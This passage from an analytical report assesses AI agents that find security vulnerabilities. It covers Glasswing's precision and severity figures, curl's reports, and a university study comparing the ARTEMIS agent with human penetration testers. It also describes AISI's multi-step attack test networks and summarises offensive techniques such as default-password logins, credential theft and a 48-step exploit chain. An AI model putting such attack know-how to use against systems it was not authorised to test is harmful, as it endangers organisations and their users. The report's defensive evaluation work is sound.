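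Luttwak and Nagli state that AI systems found every example autonomously. Wiz's researchers then validated each one "only far enough to confirm real-world impact" and told the affected organisation privately. In the municipality's case, they confirmed that the data was exposed without downloading it in bulk. The published cases are therefore probably real, and their consequences are serious. Wiz does not report how many of the agent's leads the researchers rejected, so it is less clear how often the agent raises false alarms.

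Organisations fixed "hundreds of public exposures" because of the programme. Wiz does not publish how many organisations it tested, so the figure does not show how common these exposures are. Finding 300 exposures across 300 organisations would suggest that serious flaws are common among hospitals and public services, but finding 300 across 30,000 would suggest that they are fairly rare or that the agent misses most of them. The count also includes only exposures that somebody fixed, so it cannot be used to calculate a repair rate to compare with the NSA's 70%.

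### Other programmes

The organisers of several other programmes, some of them larger, have published little about what they found.

The Canadian province of Alberta searched the most code. Its technology ministry maintains about 1,280 applications and 3,400 repositories for all 27 provincial ministries, and most of that code had never had a systematic security review. Anthropic's *Government of Alberta uses Claude to find and fix cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that around 50 agents scanned 466 million lines of code in about 20 hours. A rules engine first flagged known patterns in each repository, and Claude then reviewed the flags and cited the file and line for each finding so that developers could check it. Claude often also wrote the fix, and the ministry's engineers approved each one before release.

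At that speed, each agent got through about 130 lines a second. Cloudflare estimates that one agent session can cover only a little of a large program, so Alberta's scan was probably broad and shallow, with the rules engine determining where Claude looked. Anthropic, whose models did the work, reports that the scan found problems traditional scanners had missed. Neither Anthropic nor the provincial government's announcement, published in AWNA's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI*, gives the number of vulnerabilities. The announcement credits the scan with the province's "first complete picture" of the health and security of its systems, which is a strong claim for a 20-hour search with no published measure of coverage.

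CISA is reportedly searching US federal code with Mythos, the Anthropic model that Cloudflare also tried. *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026) attributes this to a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. Neither CISA nor Anthropic commented on the record. The amount of code scanned is unconfirmed, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Bronwen Aker, an analyst at the security company Black Hills Information Security, complained to SecurityBrief US that it was unclear what Mythos was scanning.

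In an earlier pilot, which ended in 2024, CISA tested whether security products that used AI, including language models, were better at detecting vulnerabilities in government systems. It concluded that analysts needed "substantial" time to learn the tools while the improvement "may be negligible", according to MeriTalk. Models have become far more capable since then, and CISA's reported use of Mythos suggests that it has changed its mind. Unlike the pilot, however, the current work has not produced any published findings.

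Google's Fairwind Program gives organisations tools to search their own systems, much as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does. Flynn (2026) announced it in September, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with more than 650 partners, including governments and infrastructure operators. Partners receive CodeMender, a scaffold that finds flaws and writes fixes, and a Gemini model specialised for security. The announcement includes no count of vulnerabilities. The partners hold the results, and most have good reasons not to publicise their own weaknesses.

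As such programmes multiply, several may search the same software. The US government created Gold Eagle partly to prevent this. The White House (2026) says Gold Eagle will reduce duplicate scanning and send defenders a prioritised list of threats and repairs. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes it as a clearinghouse for the growing volume of flaws that AI discovers, and says companies take part voluntarily. Its organisers have published no results.

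Bug bounties offer another way to test many companies. On HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, an AI penetration tester from the company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, warning against relying on a language model's claim that a vulnerability exists. XBOW instead confirms its findings with ordinary code. A leaderboard position reflects the number and value of accepted reports, so it is evidence that XBOW finds real flaws, but not of how many it missed.

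### What the three main programmes can show

The three main programmes counted different things as findings. In the British hackathons, a finding was a weakness in source code that a team considered worth recording, even if another defence already made it harmless. In the NSA's programme, it was a single weakness that NodeZero identified on a network, and one attack might use five to seven of these. In Scan for Good, it was an exposure that a researcher had confirmed and the owner had fixed. The five-step chain that AISI found on its own platform could therefore count as one finding under Wiz's method and five under NodeZero's.

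Before the NSA's programme began, the US Defense Department spent a year letting independent researchers look for flaws at 41 small and medium-sized contractors. PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session* gives the result as 1,015 reports, of which 401 proved to be flaws that needed repair. That is about 10 per contractor, compared with 250 in the NSA's programme. These totals are not a fair comparison of NodeZero with human testers, because the methods differed. The researchers worked from outside, while NodeZero usually worked inside the network, where there is far more to find. The researchers' reports were also independently checked, but nobody has published a similar check of NodeZero's 50,000 vulnerabilities.

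Each programme still supports a narrower conclusion. The British hackathons show that small teams with leading models can find critical flaws in code that had already passed a review, at a low token cost. The NSA's programme, which depends little on language models, shows that companies with few or no security staff will run automated tests and repair much of what they find. Scan for Good shows that an AI agent working from the internet can find flaws that would endanger patients' data or disrupt a railway. A few confirmed cases are enough to show this, even though Wiz chose which ones to publish.

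None of the three has reported how many flaws it missed. Their organisers have not published results from planting known flaws among the real ones, and they have not compared their findings with a separate, thorough assessment of the same systems.

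## How many of the reported flaws are real and serious?

Even an accurate tool can produce a report full of false alarms, because most of the places it checks contain no flaw. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 places in an organisation's code and settings, and 100 of them are flawed. It catches 80% of the flaws and wrongly flags only 1% of the other places:

- real findings = 80% of 100 = 80
- false alarms = 1% of 9,900 = 99
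- precision = 80 ÷ 179 = about 45%

More than half of the findings are false. Catching all 100 flaws would raise the share of findings that are real to only about 50%, but wrongly flagging 0.1% of the places without flaws, instead of 1%, would raise it to 89%. A checking stage, such as Cloudflare's second agent, can therefore improve a report a lot without finding any new flaws.

Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If only 10 of the 10,000 places were flawed, the same tool would produce 8 real findings and about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be 7%. A tool that is precise on neglected software may therefore produce mostly false alarms on software that experts have checked for years.

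False alarms also affect how people treat real findings. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that when alerts are noisy, developers trust them less and spend more time on triage and less on repairs.

A real flaw may still be trivial, so severity needs a separate check.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

The largest published figures on both questions come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to its Mythos models. As part of the programme, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the model found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

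By 22 May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and at least high in severity. Another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, and 165 were not real. About three-quarters of the model's mistakes were therefore overestimates of severity.

Six outside security firms working for Anthropic did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic, which built the model, did a small part itself. The firms reproduce each problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

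Anthropic does not explain how it chose the 1,752 findings for review. The software supply-chain company Echo doubts that they were a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). If Anthropic sent the most convincing findings first, the rest will be less accurate. The reviews also concentrated on the findings that looked most serious. Of the 1,900 findings the firms had reviewed by then, only about 150 can have come from the 16,817 that the model rated medium or low. Anthropic nevertheless applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model rated more serious and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable only if the reviewed findings were typical.

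#### Newer figures

Anthropic (2026) also runs a public dashboard, which covers Mythos and its other Claude models. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produced before triage, so Anthropic does not present them all as real flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates (17%) and confirmed 6,009 as real, a precision of 94.2%. Nobody has published the precision of the other 31,590. If half of them were real, the overall precision would be about 57%.

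The 94.2% is also based on a generous definition of a real bug, which includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, the affected code is not normally reachable. Anthropic explains that it gets this count from the firms and learns what the maintainers think only after they receive a report. It calls the count just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches take a long time to appear. The 94.2% also excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers without an outside review, often at the maintainers' request.

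New reviews can't fully explain why the confirmation rate rose over the autumn. On 26 August, Anthropic's dashboard showed 4,576 confirmed findings out of 5,008 reviewed, or 91.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November, the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. Even if every newly reviewed finding was real, at least 65 confirmations must have come from changed verdicts or a different way of counting. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic explains why three other totals fell, but not where the extra confirmations came from.

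The security company VulnCheck also questions the rise in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), asking how precision could improve while Anthropic was marking more than 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawing 419. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in this list as a finding of the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Such duplicates inflate the number of flaws the model appears to have found, but they are not false alarms.

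#### The missing details

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data", since Anthropic had found so many flaws and almost none had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic has reasonable answers to much of this. Publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so it follows the software industry's custom of normally waiting 90 days before disclosure, and most of that period had not yet passed in May. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, and others had asked Anthropic to slow down because they already had too many reports. But these reasons apply to individual flaws, and Anthropic could explain how it chose which findings to review without helping any attacker.

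Anthropic's public ledger of findings partly answers Schneier. It contains a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The hash is a code calculated from the finding's details, including Claude's severity rating at the time. Once the details are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that Anthropic has not changed them. A matching hash doesn't show whether the flaw was real, and the ledger's 7,349 entries cover only about a fifth of the candidates.

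### Are the severity ratings right?

Software maintainers disagree with the model's severity ratings more often than the outside firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' wherever the ledger had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers therefore upheld at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). The outside firms upheld 69% for the flaws they judged real (1,094 ÷ 1,587).

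In May, Claude had rated only 27% of all candidates high or critical, so the 91.5% doesn't mean that it calls almost everything serious. The flaws with both ratings are an unusual group, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious and maintainers usually record a rating only when they publish an advisory. Garrity does not say how many of these flaws there are. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, and its posts about Glasswing promote its products. But Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers consider its ratings too high, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of VulnCheck's criticisms.

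Echo found the same tendency in 27 published flaws. It compared the model's ratings with those that independent scorers and maintainers gave later:

| Severity | Model's rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model had rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low. Only one of its eight critical ratings held.

In two of the downgraded cases, the model's rating did not reflect how much access an attacker would need or the limits on what they could do. Temporal Server is a program that coordinates long-running tasks and keeps each group of users in a separate area. The model reported a critical flaw that would let an attacker in one area control tasks in another. Temporal's maintainers gave it a severity score of 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect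 only tasks they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. That attack requires the main administrator's secret key and only lets the attacker read data.

An early Anthropic figure was much more favourable. The AI company WaveSpeedAI cites an Anthropic write-up in which expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the 198 reports were easier to rate or the later reviewers were stricter. The difference between them shows the risk of relying on a single sample.

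It is hard to tell where the raters disagree. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that the ledger omits the facts behind each rating and that the raters may have used different methods. Human raters also disagree. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406* scores a flaw in Claude Code at 6.8, while NIST scores it at 6.1. Red Hat's score is higher partly because the exposed text might contain passwords or keys.

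The maintainers are not neutral either. They know their software best, but a high severity rating may bring them urgent work and bad publicity. Their ratings are probably more accurate than the model's, but some may be too low.

Another test of seriousness is whether attackers use the flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the others are harmless, because the aim of reporting a flaw privately is to fix it before attackers learn about it.

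### The curl project's experience

The most detailed account from a maintainer is *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and servers. He describes what happened when someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and one was a bug with no effect on security. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

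One out of five findings is a precision of 20%, far below Anthropic's 90.6%. But five findings are too few to establish a rate, and curl is a particularly hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, which left fewer flaws to find. The Mythos report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg thinks AI tools in general are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser.

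Curl still had other flaws after the Mythos scan. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had uncovered since the scan. Four were of medium severity and the rest were low.

A larger test followed in November. Curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched for open-source projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its reviewers had managed to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The service sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities in a single automated email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

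| curl's verdict | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| **Total reported as vulnerabilities** | **5** | **45** |

In November, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified something that needed fixing, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. Either percentage could be reported as the precision. The outside firms' figure may include many real bugs that are not vulnerabilities, because it counts a bug even when it falls outside the threats that a project tries to protect against. One of curl's findings suggested a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

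The model's severity ratings were much better this time. It had rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium, and curl lowered the medium one to low. Most of its mistakes were in calling ordinary bugs vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" far too often. Of the 45, 36 (80%) were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received from all sources earlier in the year. But curl had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified before.

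### When a real flaw does no harm

Several of these disagreements arose because a flaw can exist in the code without being useful to an attacker. Sometimes the attacker can't reach it, for example because the company uses a library (a package of ready-made code) but never calls the faulty function, or runs the affected program on a machine that accepts no outside connections. Fixing such a flaw can wait, but is still worthwhile because a later change may let attackers reach it.

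Another control may also block the attack, such as the backup mechanism an agent found in the British hackathons. A model that reads only one repository often misses such controls.

In other cases, the organisation has accepted the risk on purpose. A company might let its administrators run any command on a server because their job requires it. A model can mistake this for a serious flaw, as happened with curl's documented behaviour and some design choices in AISI's cloud platform.

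The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, tried to prevent these mistakes by giving the model more information. In August 2026 it scanned 230 repositories with Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how 75 project committees first wrote threat models, which set out what a project must protect, whom it trusts and which problems it leaves to whoever runs the software. Apache's security staff checked each threat model before the AI model used it.

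Apache reports few false alarms and some critical vulnerabilities. It had found with an earlier system that information about design decisions and deployment "drastically reduced false positives". It has not published a precision figure, and Anthropic donated the computing capacity, so its account is weaker evidence than a measured comparison. Apache ranks more urgent flaws above high-severity ones in code that nobody reaches, because volunteers have limited time to fix them.

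Context can also make a flaw more serious. The research group Epoch AI notes that the security company Palo Alto Networks, like Cloudflare, saw Mythos Preview combine low-severity bugs into serious exploits. An organisation that deletes every low-rated finding would lose track of the bugs used in such exploits.

### Do these results apply to whole organisations?

An organisation can't assume that 90% of its own findings will be real or that 62% of the high ratings will hold, because it differs from an open-source project in several ways. Some of these differences should improve the results.

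Assessments of organisations turn up different types of flaw from those on Anthropic's dashboard. Most of the dashboard's published vulnerabilities are memory errors, such as a program writing data past the end of the space set aside for it. A tester can often prove such an error by making the program crash. In an organisation, many findings concern permissions that are too broad or pages that show one customer's data to another. These don't cause a crash, and whether they are flaws depends on who should have access. This probably makes false alarms more common, unless the agent can test its findings on a running system.

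But most organisations' own software has had much less scrutiny than curl. If more of the places an agent checks are flawed, a larger share of the flaws it reports will be real. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the rate of false alarms better than human testers'. Cloudflare is an unusually skilled user with an elaborate scaffold, so a typical company may not do as well. ARTEMIS, the agent Lin and colleagues tested on a university network, also raised some false alarms.

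Severity should be easier for an organisation to judge than for an open-source maintainer. The maintainer has to consider everyone who might use the software, while a hospital can check whether the affected server holds patient records and who can connect to it. A model given only the code can't take these facts into account, so its severity ratings are most useful as a rough order for review. A member of staff who knows the system should decide what is urgent.

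### Do security professionals trust the results?

Some organisations may already have become more cautious. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports that the security testing company Cobalt surveyed around 450 cybersecurity professionals in 2025 and 2026. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%. The share preferring a hybrid approach, in which people support the AI, rose by 22 percentage points to 47%.

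The 9% measures exclusive reliance, although the headline treats it as a measure of trust. Someone who trusts an AI agent to search for flaws may still want a person to check the results. Use of automation in low-risk environments also rose by 22 points, to 47%, which suggests that many organisations are choosing where to use it rather than abandoning it.

In the same study, 78% said that fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show how many of the reported findings were false. Cobalt's head of security, Andrew Obadiaru, claims that unguided AI produces even more false alarms than existing scanners, but Muncaster's article gives no measurements to support this. Cobalt sells penetration testing by human experts, so it benefits if customers believe that AI can't do the job alone.

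## How much do AI agents find compared with human testers, and what do they miss?

Nobody has a complete list of an organisation's flaws, so researchers can only estimate what share of them a tester finds. One way is to have many testers search the same network and compare each tester's findings with everything the group found. The university test by Lin and colleagues, published in December 2025, allows this comparison because ten security professionals and several AI agents searched the same live networks. It appears to be the latest published comparison of this kind.

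### How the university study worked

The university's computer science networks had about 8,000 machines, mainly Unix computers and internet-connected devices, with a few running Windows. The university scanned them for known flaws every month and set deadlines for repairs. Every tester received an ordinary student login and a virtual machine with the usual hacking tools.

All ten professionals held industry certifications, and seven had found flaws in published software. They each received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours. They were told to test as they would for a client, looking for severe flaws first and judging for themselves what was worth their time.

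The researchers tried six existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, MAPTA, Incalmo and two versions of CyAgent with different models. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor, sub-agents and a triage module. ARTEMIS first writes a long to-do list and passes it to the supervisor, a model that chooses targets, starts a sub-agent for each promising lead and updates the list. Another module writes instructions for each sub-agent, including which tools suit the task. Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, with an average of just under three.

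When the supervisor submits a finding, the triage module checks that the finding describes a plausible flaw, is in scope and is not a duplicate. The module then tries to reproduce the flaw. If either step fails, the module returns the finding to the supervisor with an explanation. Otherwise, it rates the severity and writes the report.

ARTEMIS ran in two configurations. One used GPT-5 for everything. The other, the mixed version, used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and switched its supervisor between five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours, to match the human testers' working time.

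### How the researchers scored the findings

Each valid finding earned points for severity and for difficulty. Severity (W) was worth 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for a finding that was merely informative. Difficulty combined two ratings from 1 to 10, one for detecting the flaw (D) and one for exploiting it (E):

- flaw exploited: points = D + E + W
- flaw confirmed but not exploited: points = D − 0.2E + W

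For example, the mixed version of ARTEMIS reported a critical flaw in the servers that translate website names into addresses. The researchers rated it 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation. A tester would earn 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 points for exploiting such a flaw, but 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4 for only confirming it.

The researchers gave extra credit for difficult work because they wanted to measure skill. Normal penetration testing instead gives more weight to flaws that are easy to exploit, because attackers will probably use them first.

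### Where ARTEMIS ranked

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The table shows the top four testers and the other agents that found anything, using the study's labels for the people:

| Tester | Reported | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person P1 | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
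| Person P2 | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Person P4 | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The ranking depends on how findings are scored. P1 and P4 each had 13 valid findings, but P1 won and P4 came fourth. P4 mostly identified outdated software with known flaws and, judging by the low difficulty score, exploited few of them. If only severity had counted, P4 would have won and ARTEMIS would still have come second. If only the number of valid findings had counted, P1 and P4 would have tied for first, with ARTEMIS third. A hospital that wants to fix its most dangerous flaws might reasonably prefer P4's report to P1's.

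ARTEMIS was less accurate than the human testers. The ten people submitted 71 findings, of which 69 (97%) were valid, compared with 82% of the mixed version's findings and 55% of the GPT-5 version's. Of the GPT-5 version's five rejected findings, four were false alarms and one was a duplicate. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server replied "200 OK", a code that normally means success. But the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once.

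### How much did each tester find?

The people's 69 valid findings included many repeats and came to 49 distinct flaws. Dividing each tester's valid findings by 49 gives a rough measure of coverage:

- the best individuals, P1 and P4: 13 ÷ 49 = 27%
- ARTEMIS, mixed version: 9 ÷ 49 = 18% at most
- the average person: 6.9 ÷ 49 = 14%
- ARTEMIS, GPT-5 version: 6 ÷ 49 = 12% at most
- the two people with the fewest: 3 ÷ 49 = 6%

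The figures for ARTEMIS are maximums because the total should also include flaws that it found and none of the people did. Judging by the titles of the findings, the mixed version found at least four of these: open settings pages on a smart-lighting controller and on a room monitor, the flaw in the name servers, and a public file server that was hosting malware. Adding them brings the total to 53 and lowers the mixed version's coverage to 17%. This version therefore found at most five of the 49 flaws that the people found.

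Every tester's true coverage was lower, because the total leaves out the flaws that all of them missed. Statistical methods can estimate the number of missed flaws, but the study does not use them.

Nobody could have found every flaw on 8,000 machines in ten hours, but the testers also looked in different places. Lin and colleagues report that most of the people found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. P1 and P4 appear to have found no flaws in common, so together they would have found 26 of the 49, or 53%.

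Even the winner, P1, missed a serious vulnerability that eight of the ten people found. A remote-control device called TinyPilot did not require a password, so anyone could use it to take control of a Windows computer. If the university had hired only P1, it would have received 13 accurate findings but would not have learned about the exposed computer.

A single test, by a person or an AI agent, therefore finds only some of an organisation's flaws. The testers probably found a larger share of the severe flaws than these percentages suggest, because every person found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. Some of the 49 flaws were minor, such as a web server that listed the files in a folder, and an experienced tester might skip these on purpose. Still, a second tester with different habits would probably have found more new flaws than the same tester repeating the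 work, and ARTEMIS differed from the people in useful ways.

### What ARTEMIS missed

The TinyPilot flaw was easy for people because they could open the device's web page and see a Windows desktop. ARTEMIS worked through typed commands and had trouble with graphical interfaces. It looked up the device's software version online, reported two minor weaknesses in its web settings and moved on, missing the chance to control the computer.

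ARTEMIS had a more general problem of moving on too early. After finding a flaw, it tended to submit the finding immediately and turn to something else, whereas the best human testers tended to see how much further they could get by exploiting the flaw.

The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could find, with hints, four flaws it had missed. Besides TinyPilot, these were a mail server that let anyone send messages that appeared genuine, a university web page that exposed login details from its database, and a staff directory where an attacker could plant a script to run in visitors' browsers. The GPT-5 version was tested on each flaw with five levels of hint, from detailed guidance down to just the machine to examine, and had up to two hours for each of the 20 trials.

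ARTEMIS found the target flaw in 8 of the 20 trials, and found each flaw at least once. With the two weakest levels of hint, it succeeded in no more than one of eight trials. In one of those that failed, it submitted six findings about the machine with the exposed database, but not the target flaw. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out these attacks and that its main difficulty was recognising which details were suspicious. They ran only one trial for each combination of flaw and hint, so the results could easily change if the trials were repeated.

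Better instructions may help agents find some of the flaws they missed. For example, an administrator who is worried about the remote-control devices can tell the agent to examine them. But such hints only help with problems that somebody already suspects.

### What the people missed

Six human testers broke into a Dell server-management system by using its factory-set password. An older server of the same kind had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the human testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a command-line tool, set it to ignore the security warning and got in. ARTEMIS's reliance on typed commands helped it here, although it also caused it to miss the TinyPilot flaw.

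Human testers also forgot leads. One tester, P2, noted a directory server as worth investigating later but never returned to it. Other testers found that the university's directory revealed information without a login. ARTEMIS could immediately hand a lead like P2's to a sub-agent.

### What ARTEMIS cost

The GPT-5 version cost $291 in model fees for its 16 hours, or about $18 an hour. The mixed version, which came second, cost $944, or $59 an hour. Lin and colleagues compare these with $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average US salary of about $125,000. Their abstract mentions both second place and the $18 rate, but these results belong to different versions of the agent.

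If each version spent money at a steady rate, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding over the ten hours that counted, and the mixed version cost $66. A human tester paid $60 an hour who made the average 6.9 valid findings over the same period would cost $87 per finding. The agents look cheaper on these figures, though both costs are understated. The agents' figures leave out the researcher who watched every run and the staff who checked the findings. The human figure leaves out overheads, and a company that hires an outside tester usually pays much more than the tester's wage.

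### The limits of the study

Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. A longer test would probably help the human testers more than Codex, which stopped in under 20 minutes, but ARTEMIS might also have kept finding flaws. The winner, P1, researched the network extensively from outside before receiving a virtual machine, so P1's ten hours were not strictly comparable with anyone else's.

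The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results show little about how far a real intruder would get before somebody noticed. This is a minor drawback for an ordinary assessment, because a customer who wants a list of flaws usually lets the tester continue.

The study was also too small for Lin and colleagues to test whether the differences were statistically significant, as it had only ten people and one counted run of each ARTEMIS configuration. Second and third place were only five points apart, less than the value of one critical flaw. According to an appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing ARTEMIS's methods with P2's, and what they learned may account for some of its strength on this network.

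All of the models date from 2025. AISI runs a set of self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly newer model than the one behind ARTEMIS's sub-agents, had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert 8 to 12 hours each. A newer model in the same scaffold would therefore probably do considerably better than ARTEMIS, although being able to complete longer tasks does not necessarily mean wider coverage.

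### Newer comparisons with people

*AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on the most recent comparison, a study by the security testing companies NetSPI and Synack. The companies ran 22 agent configurations on five web applications and compared the results with 425 instructor-reviewed human assessments. No agent working alone consistently matched the human testers, who beat the best agents by 23 percentage points.

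The headline result appears to concern the share of vulnerabilities found, which would make it a direct measure of coverage, with a much larger human sample than Lin and colleagues had. But five web applications are a narrow test, without the thousands of machines where an agent's ability to pursue many leads at once is most useful. A further caveat is that NetSPI and Synack both sell testing by human experts.

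XBOW, whose agent topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, sells AI testing. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in 2024 XBOW's agent matched a senior tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes, and that adding GPT-5 later more than doubled the agent's performance. The post does not describe the systems in the comparison with the human tester or list what either missed, so it is better evidence of speed than of coverage.

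In competition, teams that used AI were faster on challenges from the training company Hack The Box, but the top human team solved more of them (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Each challenge has a known answer and teams can choose which ones to attempt, so the result is better evidence of problem-solving ability than of the ability to search a large network thoroughly.

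Comparing human testers with AI is also becoming harder because many testers now use AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by CREST, which accredits security testing companies. The research found that 81% of companies providing threat-led penetration tests, in which the tester imitates a particular kind of attacker, had moved beyond experimenting with AI, although they gave it limited autonomy. A customer who pays for a human test may therefore already be getting some of the agent's extra coverage.

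*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of passwords, login sessions and routes between the stages of an attack, a weakness researchers also saw in earlier agents. Such a review inevitably includes many older models, so it may understate what the best agents can now do. XBOW avoids some of the problem by using thousands of short-lived agents, each with one small task, while a separate coordinator keeps track of the whole job. Ziegler reports a 48-step attack that used a minor flaw to read a file from a server by converting the file's contents into the colours of an image.

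### Results on simulated networks

The best evidence that newer models can sustain a long attack comes from tests on simulated networks. Designers connect virtual machines and give them flaws that form a route to a final goal. AISI has two such networks, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". In "The Last Ones", an agent that already has a foothold in a company's network must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack's 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, which include stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs operate. In "Cooling Tower", the agent must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

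A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to finish The Last Ones, a small test network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, another small network, in 3 of 10. AISI notes that neither network has active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms.

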